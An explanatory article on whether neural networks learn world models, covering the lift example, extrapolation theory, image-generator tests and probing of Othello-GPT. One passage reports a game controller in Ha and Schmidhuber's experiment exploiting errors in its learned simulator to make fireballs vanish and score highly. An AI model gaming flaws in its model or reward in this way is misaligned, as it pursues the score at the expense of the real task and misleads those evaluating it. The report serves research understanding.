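# Whether deep neural networks can generalise to human-level world models, and the fixes proposed

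## What a world model is, and what it means to generalise

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an internal representation of the states a system can be in and how it moves between them, accurate enough to use for prediction and planning. People appear to have such models of traffic, kitchens and one another. Whether the neural networks behind today's AI systems also have them is an open question, because a network can give right answers in familiar situations by other means, such as many narrow, unrelated rules. The two kinds of network behave differently in new situations, where the narrow rules may no longer apply.

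### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or codes that stand for words, passes them through a series of layers and puts out more numbers. A deep network has many layers. The parameters start out random, so the output does too. During training, an algorithm feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, and adjusts them all accordingly. It repeats this millions or billions of times. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. The network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that encodes it, and its latent space is the space of all such patterns.

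Most language models are transformers, which relate each element of a sequence to the elements before it, so a name at the top of a page can directly affect what the model predicts at the bottom. They learn by next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might follow, and its error is large when it gave the true next token a low probability. Because the text already contains the next token, developers need no one to label it and can train on a good part of the internet.

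A foundation model is a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. One way to adapt it is fine-tuning, or further training on a small, specific dataset. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the network tries things, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

### A lift with five floors

Take a lift in a five-storey building, with an up button and a down button. Each press moves the car one floor, except that "up" on floor 5 and "down" on floor 1 do nothing. The car starts on floor 1. The whole world model fits on three lines:

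- States: S = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}
- Actions: A = {up, down}
- Transitions: T(s, up) = min(s + 1, 5) and T(s, down) = max(s − 1, 1)

The transition function T takes the present state and an action and returns the next state. A state is everything about the present situation that matters for what can happen next, which here is just the floor. "Up, up" takes the car to floor 3. So does "up, up, up, down", and so does "down, up, up", where the first press has no effect. Given the same next presses, a system with the right model makes the same predictions after all three histories. Twenty presses allow 1,048,576 different histories, but all of them end on one of five floors, so the model can discard most of the differences between them.

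Researchers in reinforcement learning write the same idea with probabilities, since many environments are partly random. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a learned distribution p(s′, o′, r | s, a), which predicts the next state s′, the next observation o′ and the reward r from the current state s and an action a. The definition separates observations from states because an agent seldom sees everything that matters. For example, a passenger in a lift without a floor display has to infer the floor from the button presses so far, and a learned model often has to infer the state in a similar way.

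This formal definition is easy to satisfy. *From Tokens to States* (2026) shows that every language model meets it if each possible sequence of tokens counts as a separate state, choosing the next token counts as the action, and appending that token counts as the transition. Applied to the lift, this approach makes "up, up" and "up, up, up, down" different states, and the formulas hold without recording that both histories end on floor 3. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) makes a related criticism, that many tasks in the field fit the standard equations without serving the purpose of a world model. A more telling test is whether a network groups histories by the state of the world they lead to. A network can fail this test by separating histories that lead to the same floor or by grouping histories that lead to different ones.

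Models also differ in the questions they can be used to answer. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a scale that Jacob Andreas of MIT proposed, using the solar system as an example. The scale runs from a look-up table of memorised answers, to a map, to an orrery (a mechanical model whose planets move), to a simulator that includes the forces and so can predict what would happen if the sun were heavier. For the lift, these would be a list of past journeys, a drawing of the five floors, a toy lift with working buttons, and a model of the motor and wiring that could be used to work out what would happen if a button broke. People who claim that a network "has a world model" may mean any of the top three.

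### From Craik to learned simulators

The idea of a world model predates deep learning. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thought predicts events in three steps: it translates an outside process into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. He pointed to machines that already did this, such as Lord Kelvin's tide predictor. Its pulleys and levers looked nothing like the sea, but they combined oscillations so that the machine's output rose and fell with the tide. Craik defined a model as any physical system that shares the "relation-structure" of the process it imitates. An organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives there more easily than in the world, much as engineers test a small hull in a tank before building the ship.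 He also expected any such model to break down somewhere, because it differs from the process it copies.

Early AI researchers built their models by hand. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes SHRDLU, a late-1960s program that answered questions about blocks on a table, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who by the late 1980s had given up on explicit models because "the world is its own best model". In 1990, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber instead trained a network to predict the inputs that would follow an action.

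*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) revived that design with modern networks and video games. The system had three parts. A vision network compressed each frame of the game into a short list of numbers. A memory network predicted the next list from the current one, the player's action and its record of what came before. A very small controller, with 867 parameters in the racing game, chose the actions. The first two parts learned from 10,000 rounds of random play. In the racing game, the controller averaged 632 points with the vision network alone and 906 when the memory network was added. The game counts as solved at 900.

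For a second game, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player, the controller trained only inside the memory network's predictions, a machine version of Craik's trial of alternatives in the head. It then survived about 1,100 time steps on average in the real game, where 750 counts as solved.

The same experiment gave an early example of a controller exploiting errors in a learned model. In some runs the controller moved in ways that made half-formed fireballs vanish, which the real game does not allow. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a controller will tend to find policies that lead into states far from the training data, where the learned model is wrong. They could also set how random the simulated game was. At the lowest setting the monsters never fired, and the controller scored 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 in simulation but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play.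 More randomness made the errors harder to exploit, and the good result came from such a setting. The model was still inaccurate, and could not even keep track of how many monsters there were.

### Heuristics and inductive bias

Suppose someone trains a network on records of real journeys in the lift. Passengers rarely press "down" on the ground floor or "up" at the top, so the network can predict the floor almost perfectly by starting at 1, adding the ups and subtracting the downs. This counting rule is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that works in some situations and need not agree with the rules used in others. Another heuristic is "four ups in a row means floor 5", which is true from any starting floor. After "down, up, up, up, up", the counting rule gives floor 4 and the other rule gives floor 5. A network can hold both rules as long as the two never conflict in the training data.

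Real systems have learned rules of this sort. Mitchell describes a network built to tell harmless skin lesions from malignant ones. It learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its training photographs. A program that played the game Breakout very well failed when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. Both systems predate large language models, so they show only that a system can score well after learning a wrong rule.

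A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some kinds of answer over others when the data allow several. It comes from the design of the network, the training algorithm and the form of the task. Every learner has one, since no finite set of journeys rules out every wrong theory of how the lift works.

### Three kinds of generalisation

Generalising means doing well on cases that were not in the training data, and these cases can be new in different ways. The training distribution is the range of situations the data came from and how often each occurs. Suppose the training distribution for the lift consists of journeys of up to twenty presses. Some include a useless press at the top and others include one at the bottom, but none includes both.

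**New cases from the same distribution** are fresh journeys that the examiner collects in the same way as the old ones. The exact sequences may be new, but they resemble the old ones in every respect that a heuristic relies on. Most machine-learning benchmarks began as tests of this kind, which a patchwork of rules can pass.

**New combinations of familiar elements.** The examiner presses "up" six times, "down" five times and "up" once. Two presses do nothing at the top and one does nothing at the bottom, so the car stops on floor 2, while the counting rule gives 3. Success on such a journey is combinatorial generalisation. Every element of the journey appeared in the training data, so a network that tracks the floor will handle it like any other.

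**Values or rules outside the training range.** Extrapolation is prediction for values beyond those in the data. A journey of 200 presses is easy for the right model, which needs only the current floor and the next button. An eight-storey building is much harder, because even a perfect model of the five-storey lift will be wrong the first time someone presses "up" on floor 5. Its data contains no evidence of a sixth floor. The learner needs a more general model in which the number of floors can vary, and some sign that it has varied. The same applies to a lift rewired to move two floors at a time.

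Out-of-distribution generalisation means handling situations the training distribution did not cover. Strictly, this includes the new combinations, but they deserve a separate name because the data contain what a learner needs to get them right, which is often untrue of a changed rule. A person could not guess the sixth floor unprompted, so it would be unfair to fault a network for failing to do so, but a person would work it out after one ride.

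### What "human-level" could mean

That last ability, responding correctly when the rules change, is one of several things people may mean when they call a model human-level. They may also mean that it covers a wide range of subjects, learns from few examples, or can use what it learned for one task in another. A network that learned the lift from a million journeys might adapt to the rewired version at once, and so match people at handling changed rules, while needing far more examples than they do to learn the lift in the first place.

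Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, distinguished between these criteria in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2025. He said that a fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of a language model's training data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that the models make. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Both he and Patel expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought current models resembled the first. What he counted as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) depended on the criterion. In 2023 he told Patel that the term was ambiguous and that an average undergraduate would qualify. In 2025 he said that "a human being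 is not an AGI", because people lack most knowledge and rely on learning as they go.

Evolution complicates comparisons of learning speed between people and neural networks. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but relies on eyesight and a sense of movement that evolved over a very long time, so the ten hours understate the preparation. Sutskever accepts that evolution helps with vision and locomotion, but he thinks it explains much less in mathematics and programming, which people learn quickly even though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people have a better way of learning in general, beyond any inherited knowledge.

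### What prediction at scale produces

Researchers disagree about what a network acquires when it learns to predict enormous amounts of data. Some hold that it acquires world models, because the best way to predict text is to represent whatever produced the text. Sutskever made this argument in a March 2023 conversation, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). For example, if a detective novel breaks off just as the detective is about to name the culprit, a reader has to have understood the clues to predict the next word. Others hold that training rewards correct predictions however the network reaches them, and that memorised text and heuristics are often enough to produce them. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that predicting tokens accurately does not by itself amount to modelling how states change, though it accepts that language models represent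 some states and treats the matter as one of degree. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, goes further, holding that training on language alone will never be enough.

The lift example partly supports each side. Five states and a transition rule are far more compact than a list of a million histories, so pressure to compress the data favours them. But the counting rule is also compact, and it is almost as accurate if useless presses are rare. Which one a network learns depends on the data and on the network's inductive bias, and the argument from prediction determines neither.

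Sutskever's statements have shifted in emphasis. Quanta Magazine names him, with Geoffrey Hinton and Chris Olah, among the prominent researchers to whom it seemed obvious that a language model must contain a small-scale model of reality. The magazine judged in 2025 that the networks appear to learn "bags of heuristics" instead. In his November interview with Patel, Sutskever said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. He gave the example of a model that fixes one programming error by introducing another, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He suspected that companies contribute to the gap between test scores and practical use by choosing reinforcement-learning tasks that resemble the tests. Days later, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he added that scaling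 up current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

He did not take back the earlier claim. A network may well have formed partial models of many things and still need far more data than a person, or fail to apply what it learned to a new task. His evidence was everyday experience with the systems of the time, not an experiment, and he declined to describe the learning principle he believes is missing. He has a stake in the answer, because his company has raised $3 billion to look for new methods.

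## What a network does outside the range of its training data

A neural network produces an output for any numbers it receives, however little they resemble its training data. For some simple networks, researchers can work out that output in advance. The output depends on the network's design, its training data and how the new input differs from that data.

### Why many networks continue in a straight line

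The simplest deep network is a feedforward network, or multilayer perceptron. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant (called the bias, but unrelated to inductive bias) and applies a fixed activation function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its graph is flat up to zero and then rises in a straight line.

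With one input x and one layer of n such units, the network computes

f(x) = c + a₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₙ·ReLU(wₙx + bₙ)

Each unit puts one bend in the graph, at the point where wᵢx + bᵢ = 0. Between bends the graph is straight, so a network with many units can follow a curve closely in short pieces. But the number of bends is finite, and beyond the last one the graph continues as a straight line.

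This argument leaves open where the last bend falls, which could be a long way outside the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the straightening happens quickly in a two-layer ReLU network trained to reduce squared error. Their proof assumes an idealised kind of training, the "neural tangent kernel" (NTK) regime, in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random parameters and learns in infinitely small steps. Under those conditions training is equivalent to kernel regression, an older statistical method that is much easier to analyse. Pick any direction v from the origin (the point where every input is zero), go a distance t along it, and then take a further step h. The theorem gives the change in the output:

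f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → βᵥ·h as t → ∞

The constant slope βᵥ depends on the direction and the training data, and the gap between it and the actual slope shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. Real networks have a finite width, so Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks with various depths, widths and learning rates. They fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, and R² was above 0.99 in every case (1 is a perfect fit).

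Suppose such a network learns y = x² from examples with x between −2 and 2. At x = 2 the curve has a slope of 4. If the network keeps that slope beyond x = 2, it predicts 4 + 4(x − 2), which is 4x − 4.

| x | True value, x² | Prediction, 4x − 4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 36 | 64 |

The error is (x − 2)², so it grows with the square of the distance past the edge. A real network's slope would differ somewhat from 4, because training fits it to all the data, but no slope makes a straight line follow a parabola. Adding units improves the fit between −2 and 2 but doesn't fix this, because the training error depends only on that interval. In the experiments, ReLU networks failed this way on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

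The networks did much better when the target function was linear. Xu and colleagues proved that a network learns such a function correctly everywhere if it has enough data and the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. It needs examples on both sides of zero because a ReLU network can use one slope for positive values and another for negative ones. Errors were much larger when the training data covered only some directions, for instance when one input never varied. The paper compares this with a photograph collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing and the network may extrapolate wrongly.

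The straight line comes from the ReLU function, so networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. Two-layer networks whose units square their inputs extrapolated x² well, but four-layer ones did not, because stacking the squares produces higher powers. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns against predicting a network's behaviour from a single unit. The measured GELU network kept growing in both directions, although the GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is nearly straight on one side and flat on the other, which suggests that the network should level off in one direction. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that even ReLU networks extrapolate quadratically at unfamiliar points very close to the origin.

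### Leaving the network only a linear part to learn

If feedforward networks extrapolate linear functions well, a designer can build the nonlinear part of a task into the architecture and let the network learn the linear part. Xu and colleagues used this idea to explain why some networks find shortest paths in graphs far larger than those they trained on. A graph is a set of points joined by links, such as towns joined by roads.

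The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a starting town to every other town by repeating one step. For each town u, it takes every neighbour v, adds v's best distance so far to the length w of the road between them, and keeps the smallest total:

dₖ(u) = min over neighbours v of [dₖ₋₁(v) + w(v, u)]

For example, if one neighbour is 3 km from the start and 4 km from u, and another is 5 km from the start and 1 km from u, the new distance is 6 km, the smaller of 3 + 4 and 5 + 1.

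A graph neural network has a similar structure. It stores some numbers for each point and updates them in rounds. In each round, it applies a small feedforward network to each neighbour's numbers and the link to that neighbour, then combines the results. Most designs add the results, so the feedforward network has to imitate taking the minimum, which is nonlinear, and it will do this badly outside its training range. If the design takes the minimum instead, the feedforward network only has to learn to add a distance and a road length, which is linear. In the experiments, networks that took minimums did better than networks that added when the test graphs had new sizes, structures and link lengths. The choice mattered much less inside the training range, so the difference could easily have gone unnoticed in an ordinary test.

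Researchers can also put the nonlinear part of a problem into the network's inputs. For several bodies moving under gravity, Xu and colleagues precomputed the nonlinear term in Newton's law for each pair, which is the mass of one body times the separation vector, divided by the cube of the distance. This added no information, since the network already had the masses and positions, but the network extrapolated better to unseen masses and distances. Researchers have also tried building assumptions into networks that learn planetary orbits.

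In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a stronger guarantee for shortest paths. They penalised every non-zero parameter and chose a small set of simple training graphs. On those graphs, a network that takes minimums cannot be accurate with fewer non-zero parameters than the Bellman-Ford algorithm needs, so the network with the lowest penalised error must carry out that algorithm. A network that comes close to this minimum has a proportionally small error on graphs of any size. The proof covers a fixed number of rounds, K, which is enough to find the best routes of up to K links. It also assumes that training gets near the minimum. The experiments supported this assumption, using a more practical version of the penalty.

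The same principle can determine whether a network handles a feature it has never seen. In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers (2021) trained networks to copy five-digit binary numbers using only even numbers, which end in 0, then tested them on odd numbers. A fully connected network, in which every input has its own separate weights, copied only 12% of the odd numbers correctly. The last input was always zero during training, so training never adjusted the weights attached to it. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, copied all of them correctly. It succeeded because it can compute fewer functions than the fully connected network, and the functions it cannot compute were wrong for this task.

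In each case, the designer knew something about the form of the answer before training. Xu and colleagues accept that finding the right nonlinearity often takes expertise or a long search, but they suggest that training on broad unlabelled data may sometimes supply it.

### Drift towards a constant

Image classifiers often behave differently from the x² network. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as images or texts become less like the training data, a network's predictions tend to approach one fixed output. This output is usually close to the "optimal constant solution", the single answer that would give the lowest average error on the training data. For a classifier trained on ten equally common digits, that answer is a 10% probability for each digit. For y = x², with squared error and training inputs spread evenly from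 −2 to 2, it is the average of x², or 4/3. A network whose output reached this constant would predict about 1.3 at x = 5, where the straight line gives 16.

The evidence covers eight datasets, three ways of measuring error, and both convolutional networks and transformers. The researchers measured how unfamiliar the new data was by training a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant.

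Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the way activity passes through the layers. After training, the weights in each layer respond mainly to the few directions in latent space that familiar inputs use. Unfamiliar inputs produce activity that lies partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of it. By the last layers, little of the input's effect remains, and the biases, which do not depend on the input, dominate the output. The researchers computed the output that the biases alone would produce and found that it was close to the optimal constant. They also proved a version of the shrinking effect for a simplified class of deep ReLU networks.

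The rule has exceptions. Adversarial images, which are altered to fool a network, produced more activity than normal images and moved the predictions away from the constant. When the researchers blurred the faces in photographs, the predictions of a network that estimated people's ages drifted to the constant, but when they added speckled noise, it predicted higher ages. The researchers suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

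The two accounts are compatible because they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. In the theorem on straight lines, the input grows without limit, and a ReLU network's output tends to grow with it. Kang and colleagues studied inputs with many dimensions, such as photographs, whose content changes but whose numerical values stay within their usual range, and their proof restricts inputs to a fixed size. The straight-line account therefore suits cases where a few measured quantities go beyond their earlier values, while drift to a constant suits a noisy photograph or a drawing of a familiar object. Neither account is a complete theory, and Kang and colleagues do not claim to know exactly when the drift occurs.

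A network's architecture can also stop its output from growing without limit. Layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, rescales the activity in a layer to a fixed average and spread. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one such layer keeps the output of an infinitely wide network within bounds, however far the input lies from the training data. This prevents absurdly large predictions, but a bounded output cannot follow x², or even a sloping straight line, indefinitely.

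Drift to a constant output can be useful if the constant is a cautious answer. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each choice in an image-labelling task, where a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and declining to answer scored 0. With ten labels, the average reward for choosing any label is −3.5, so a network whose predictions drift to the averages will decline to answer. The networks declined more often as the images became less familiar, while an ordinary classifier, trained only to pick the right label, almost never declined. The reward-predicting networks therefore fail more safely on unfamiliar images, though they still do not identify what the images show.

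### Whether networks "only interpolate"

Critics of deep learning sometimes say that networks only interpolate, meaning that they fill in between known examples and cannot go beyond them. With a single input, a network trained on values from −2 to 2 interpolates at 1.5 and extrapolates at 5. With more inputs, the usual definition relies on the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the data points. If the data points were pins on a flat board, the hull would be the area inside a rubber band stretched round them. A prediction for a point inside the hull counts as interpolation, and one for a point outside it counts as extrapolation.

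Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions almost every new input lies outside the convex hull of the training data. They start from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 for N points drawn at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of those points goes to 1 if N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if smaller. For d = 100 the threshold is about 11 trillion points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) made the same point earlier, explaining that most of the volume of a high-dimensional object lies near its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, over 99% of the volume is in the outer twentieth of the radius, so nearly every point lies farther out than all the others in some direction.

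Real images do not fill a ball evenly, and a trained network's latent space might bring new images inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. When they used 10 of the representation's 512 dimensions, 90% of the test photographs fell inside the hull of the training photographs. With 20 dimensions the share fell to 26%, and with 30 to 1%.

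By this definition, the claim that networks only interpolate is false, because successful image classifiers extrapolate on nearly every photograph they receive. But the definition is a poor guide to whether a network will succeed, as Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude. An ordinary new photograph of a dog and a picture of pure noise both lie outside the hull. *Over-parameterization* (2022), which also found extrapolation in a 64-dimensional space of features, describes the extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited", so a point's distance from the hull may matter more than whether it is outside. At x = 5, the x² network's single input is outside the training range in the ordinary sense, and its answer is still wrong.

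People who use the phrase often mean instead that a network can only answer by similarity to its training examples. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) tests this claim using a task with a hidden XOR rule (the answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). It withholds the relevant cases from training so that similarity to the training examples provably gives the wrong answer. Four standard methods, including nearest neighbours, scored 0%. A two-layer transformer recovered the rule in 47 of 60 runs but failed in the other 13, even though the task was very small. This refutes the claim that transformers can never go beyond similarity, but according to the paper it does not prove that large language models do so in practice.

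### Size, position, rotation and count in image generators

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, measured how far image generators extrapolate when the experimenter controls all the training data. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The researchers trained these models from scratch on simple drawings, 64 pixels wide, each labelled with a number for the size, position, angle or count of its objects. They then requested images with values that were absent from the training data.

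In the size test, the models trained on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. They drew unseen radii within that range, such as 12.5, correctly 97% of the time, and radii outside the range correctly 52% of the time. All three runs, which differed only in their random starting parameters, succeeded up to a radius of 24 and failed from 27. Researchers have seen video models fall back on the nearest training size, but doing that here would have scored only 7%, so the models had learned something about size that held a few pixels beyond the training range.

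Changing the training range moved the limits:

| Training radii (pixels) | Radii drawn successfully |
|---|---|
| 9 to 16 | 5 to 18 |
| 5 to 20 | 3 to 24 |
| 11 to 26 | 7 to at least 32 |

The model in the first row failed on circles with a radius above 18, but the model in the second row drew one with a radius of 24 on the same canvas. The first model's limit therefore came from its training data, not from the size of the circles. Each row describes a single run, so the exact limits could change with another random start.

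The models did worse on positions outside the training area. Accuracy fell to 49% at 4.6 pixels outside it and to 11% at 5.8 pixels, and the models tended to shift distant circles inwards.

Chance can greatly affect how well a network handles rotations outside its training range. In one test, ten networks were trained on arrows at every angle from 45° to 315°. Their results inside that range were almost identical, so testing them on familiar angles could not have shown which would fail outside it. Outside the range, four were accurate at every angle, three made moderate errors, and three failed badly near 0°, the angle furthest from the training data. The data and the design were the same each time, so only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples can explain the difference.

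The counting models were trained on pictures of two to seven circles, then had to draw 0, 1, 8 and 9. One model shown in the paper usually drew 1, 8 and 9 correctly but almost never 0, drawing one to three circles instead of an empty frame. A model from another run correctly left the frame empty for 0 but failed on the other three numbers. Average accuracy over three runs was 52.5%, with a very large spread, so the first model's results do not describe the method in general.

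Increasing the training data from 10,000 to 80,000 images of the same kind left extrapolation unchanged, within the variation between runs, for all four skills. A model about fourteen times larger did better on average at position and count but not at size or rotation. The form of the input mattered more. When the model received the requested size as a plain number passed through a linear layer, accuracy outside the training range was 52%, compared with 7% when the researchers encoded the number as a set of waves. In a single run that replaced the number with sentences stating the size, accuracy fell to 13% on unseen sizes inside the training range and was zero outside it. Plain numbers already contain the order of the sizes, which the model otherwise has to learn.

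The researchers also prompted eight pretrained text-to-image models for red circles and arrows. None followed the requested size better than chance. When the requested diameter grew by ten units, the drawn circle grew by less than one. The model that was best at counting was right 58% of the time. These failures show that training on large collections of images had not taught the models to follow sizes reliably, but they cannot show how the models extrapolate, because the contents of those collections are unknown.

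The models handled new combinations of familiar values much better than new values, provided training included enough variety. When they learned colour and shape together, they drew every withheld combination correctly once each shape had appeared in about six colours. With a fixed number of images, showing more combinations helped, but showing more examples of the same combinations did not. A single value outside its training range could still disrupt the others. In models trained on both position and size, requesting a position outside the training area reduced accuracy on familiar sizes from nearly 100% to 9%.

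## Evidence of world models inside trained networks

Researchers often cannot tell how a network works from its outputs alone. The ten arrow-drawing models, for instance, gave nearly identical results on familiar angles and very different ones elsewhere. Researchers can instead look at a network's internal activity. If learning to predict a sequence leads a network to model whatever produced it, as Sutskever argued using the example of a detective novel, then the state of that process should appear somewhere in that activity. This is much easier to check for a board game than for a novel, because nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a novel.

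### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

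The network, called Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves such as "D3, E3", with each square represented by an arbitrary token. Its training data did not state that there was a board, that discs had colours or that B4 was next to C4. A disc can change colour many times, so the list does not directly show who holds a square. As with the lift, many histories lead to the same state. The legal moves depend only on the board position and whose turn it is.

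Li and colleagues trained one version on about 80% of 140,000 games between tournament players, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. Both were trained to predict the next move, not to win. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time for the tournament version and 0.01% for the random-move version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained a second one on 20 million games, excluding any that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The second network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so memorised sequences cannot explain its success. C5 still occurs later in other games, so this tests combinatorial generalisation.

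The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT using probes, which are small models trained to read some quantity from a network's internal activity. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and each produces 512 numbers for every move in the list. For each layer, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from these numbers, x. A linear probe computes softmax(Wx), where W is a table of learned weights and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A non-linear probe computes softmax(W₁·ReLU(W₂x)), which makes it a small neural network.

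| Lowest error at any layer | Untrained network | Tournament games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The non-linear probe could recover almost the whole board from the network trained on random games. The linear probe did little better on trained networks than on an untrained one, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board non-linearly.

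### Changing the board inside the network

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the board. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the internal activity and watched the predictions. Suppose the probe reads a white disc on E6, and the researchers want the network to continue as if the disc were black. They keep the probe fixed and adjust the activity:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α sets the size of the step. Repeating the step changes the activity until the probe's reading is a black disc. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers also use activity from before the edit. In one example, the next layer changed the disc back to its original colour. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at each layer from the middle of the network to the end.

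Li and colleagues tested the edit on 1,000 cases. If the altered board had N legal moves, the network's N most probable predictions should have been those moves, so they counted each wrong or missing move as an error. Editing the network's activity reduced the average from 2.68 errors per case to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards could not have appeared in training, so the network must have computed the legal moves from the altered board.

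The same technique shows which squares affect a prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on tournament games, many other squares also affected predictions, which makes sense because experts choose moves for strategic reasons.

### The "mine or yours" encoding

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could read the board after all when trained to classify each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours", instead of black or white. Its accuracy reached 99.6%, while the linear probe for black and white never got above 75%.

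Converting between the two sets of labels is simple, but a linear probe cannot do it. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, which is an XOR rule that no single weighted sum can express. The earlier probe failed because it was trained to predict the colours that a human spectator sees. The player's point of view is more convenient for a network that predicts moves for both sides, since the same rule of capture then applies on every turn.

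The result strengthened the case because a linear probe does very little computation, so the board must already be almost explicit in the network's activity. The result also strengthened the case by making the edits much simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added one fixed list of numbers, the probe's direction for "mine" on that square, to the activity at each layer. This produced 0.10 errors per case, about as good as the earlier method. They also erased discs by adding the direction for "empty", which produced 0.02 errors per case, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

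In the second half of the game, from about move 30, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. A shortcut may be enough to find these moves when few squares are empty. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it seems to use both that representation and a simpler shortcut.

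Studies of other networks and puzzles have found similar results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that all of them learned the board layout, with similar features. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer on worked Sudoku solutions. Its internal representation was organised around the rows, columns and boxes to which the rules apply, rather than the contents of each cell. As in Othello, a researcher who looked only for the most obvious human description would have missed it.

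### What a probe can and cannot show

The list of moves determines the board. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore compute the board itself from activity that merely preserves the moves, and the researcher would wrongly credit the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials. They proposed a check for probes on language models. The researcher gives every word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The network cannot have learned these labels, so any success comes from the probe:

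selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For example, a probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the random one has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 97% is weak evidence. A simpler probe that scores 95% and 60% gives much better evidence. In Hewitt and Liang's tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than non-linear ones of similar accuracy. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that random labels make a poor comparison, because the best solution is to memorise them, which is unlike any real language task.

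Li and colleagues used the untrained network as their control. The non-linear probe had an error rate of about 25% on it, so the probe could not compute the board from just any network activity. But training might have arranged the list of moves in a form that let the probe finish the calculation. The linear result makes this explanation much less plausible.

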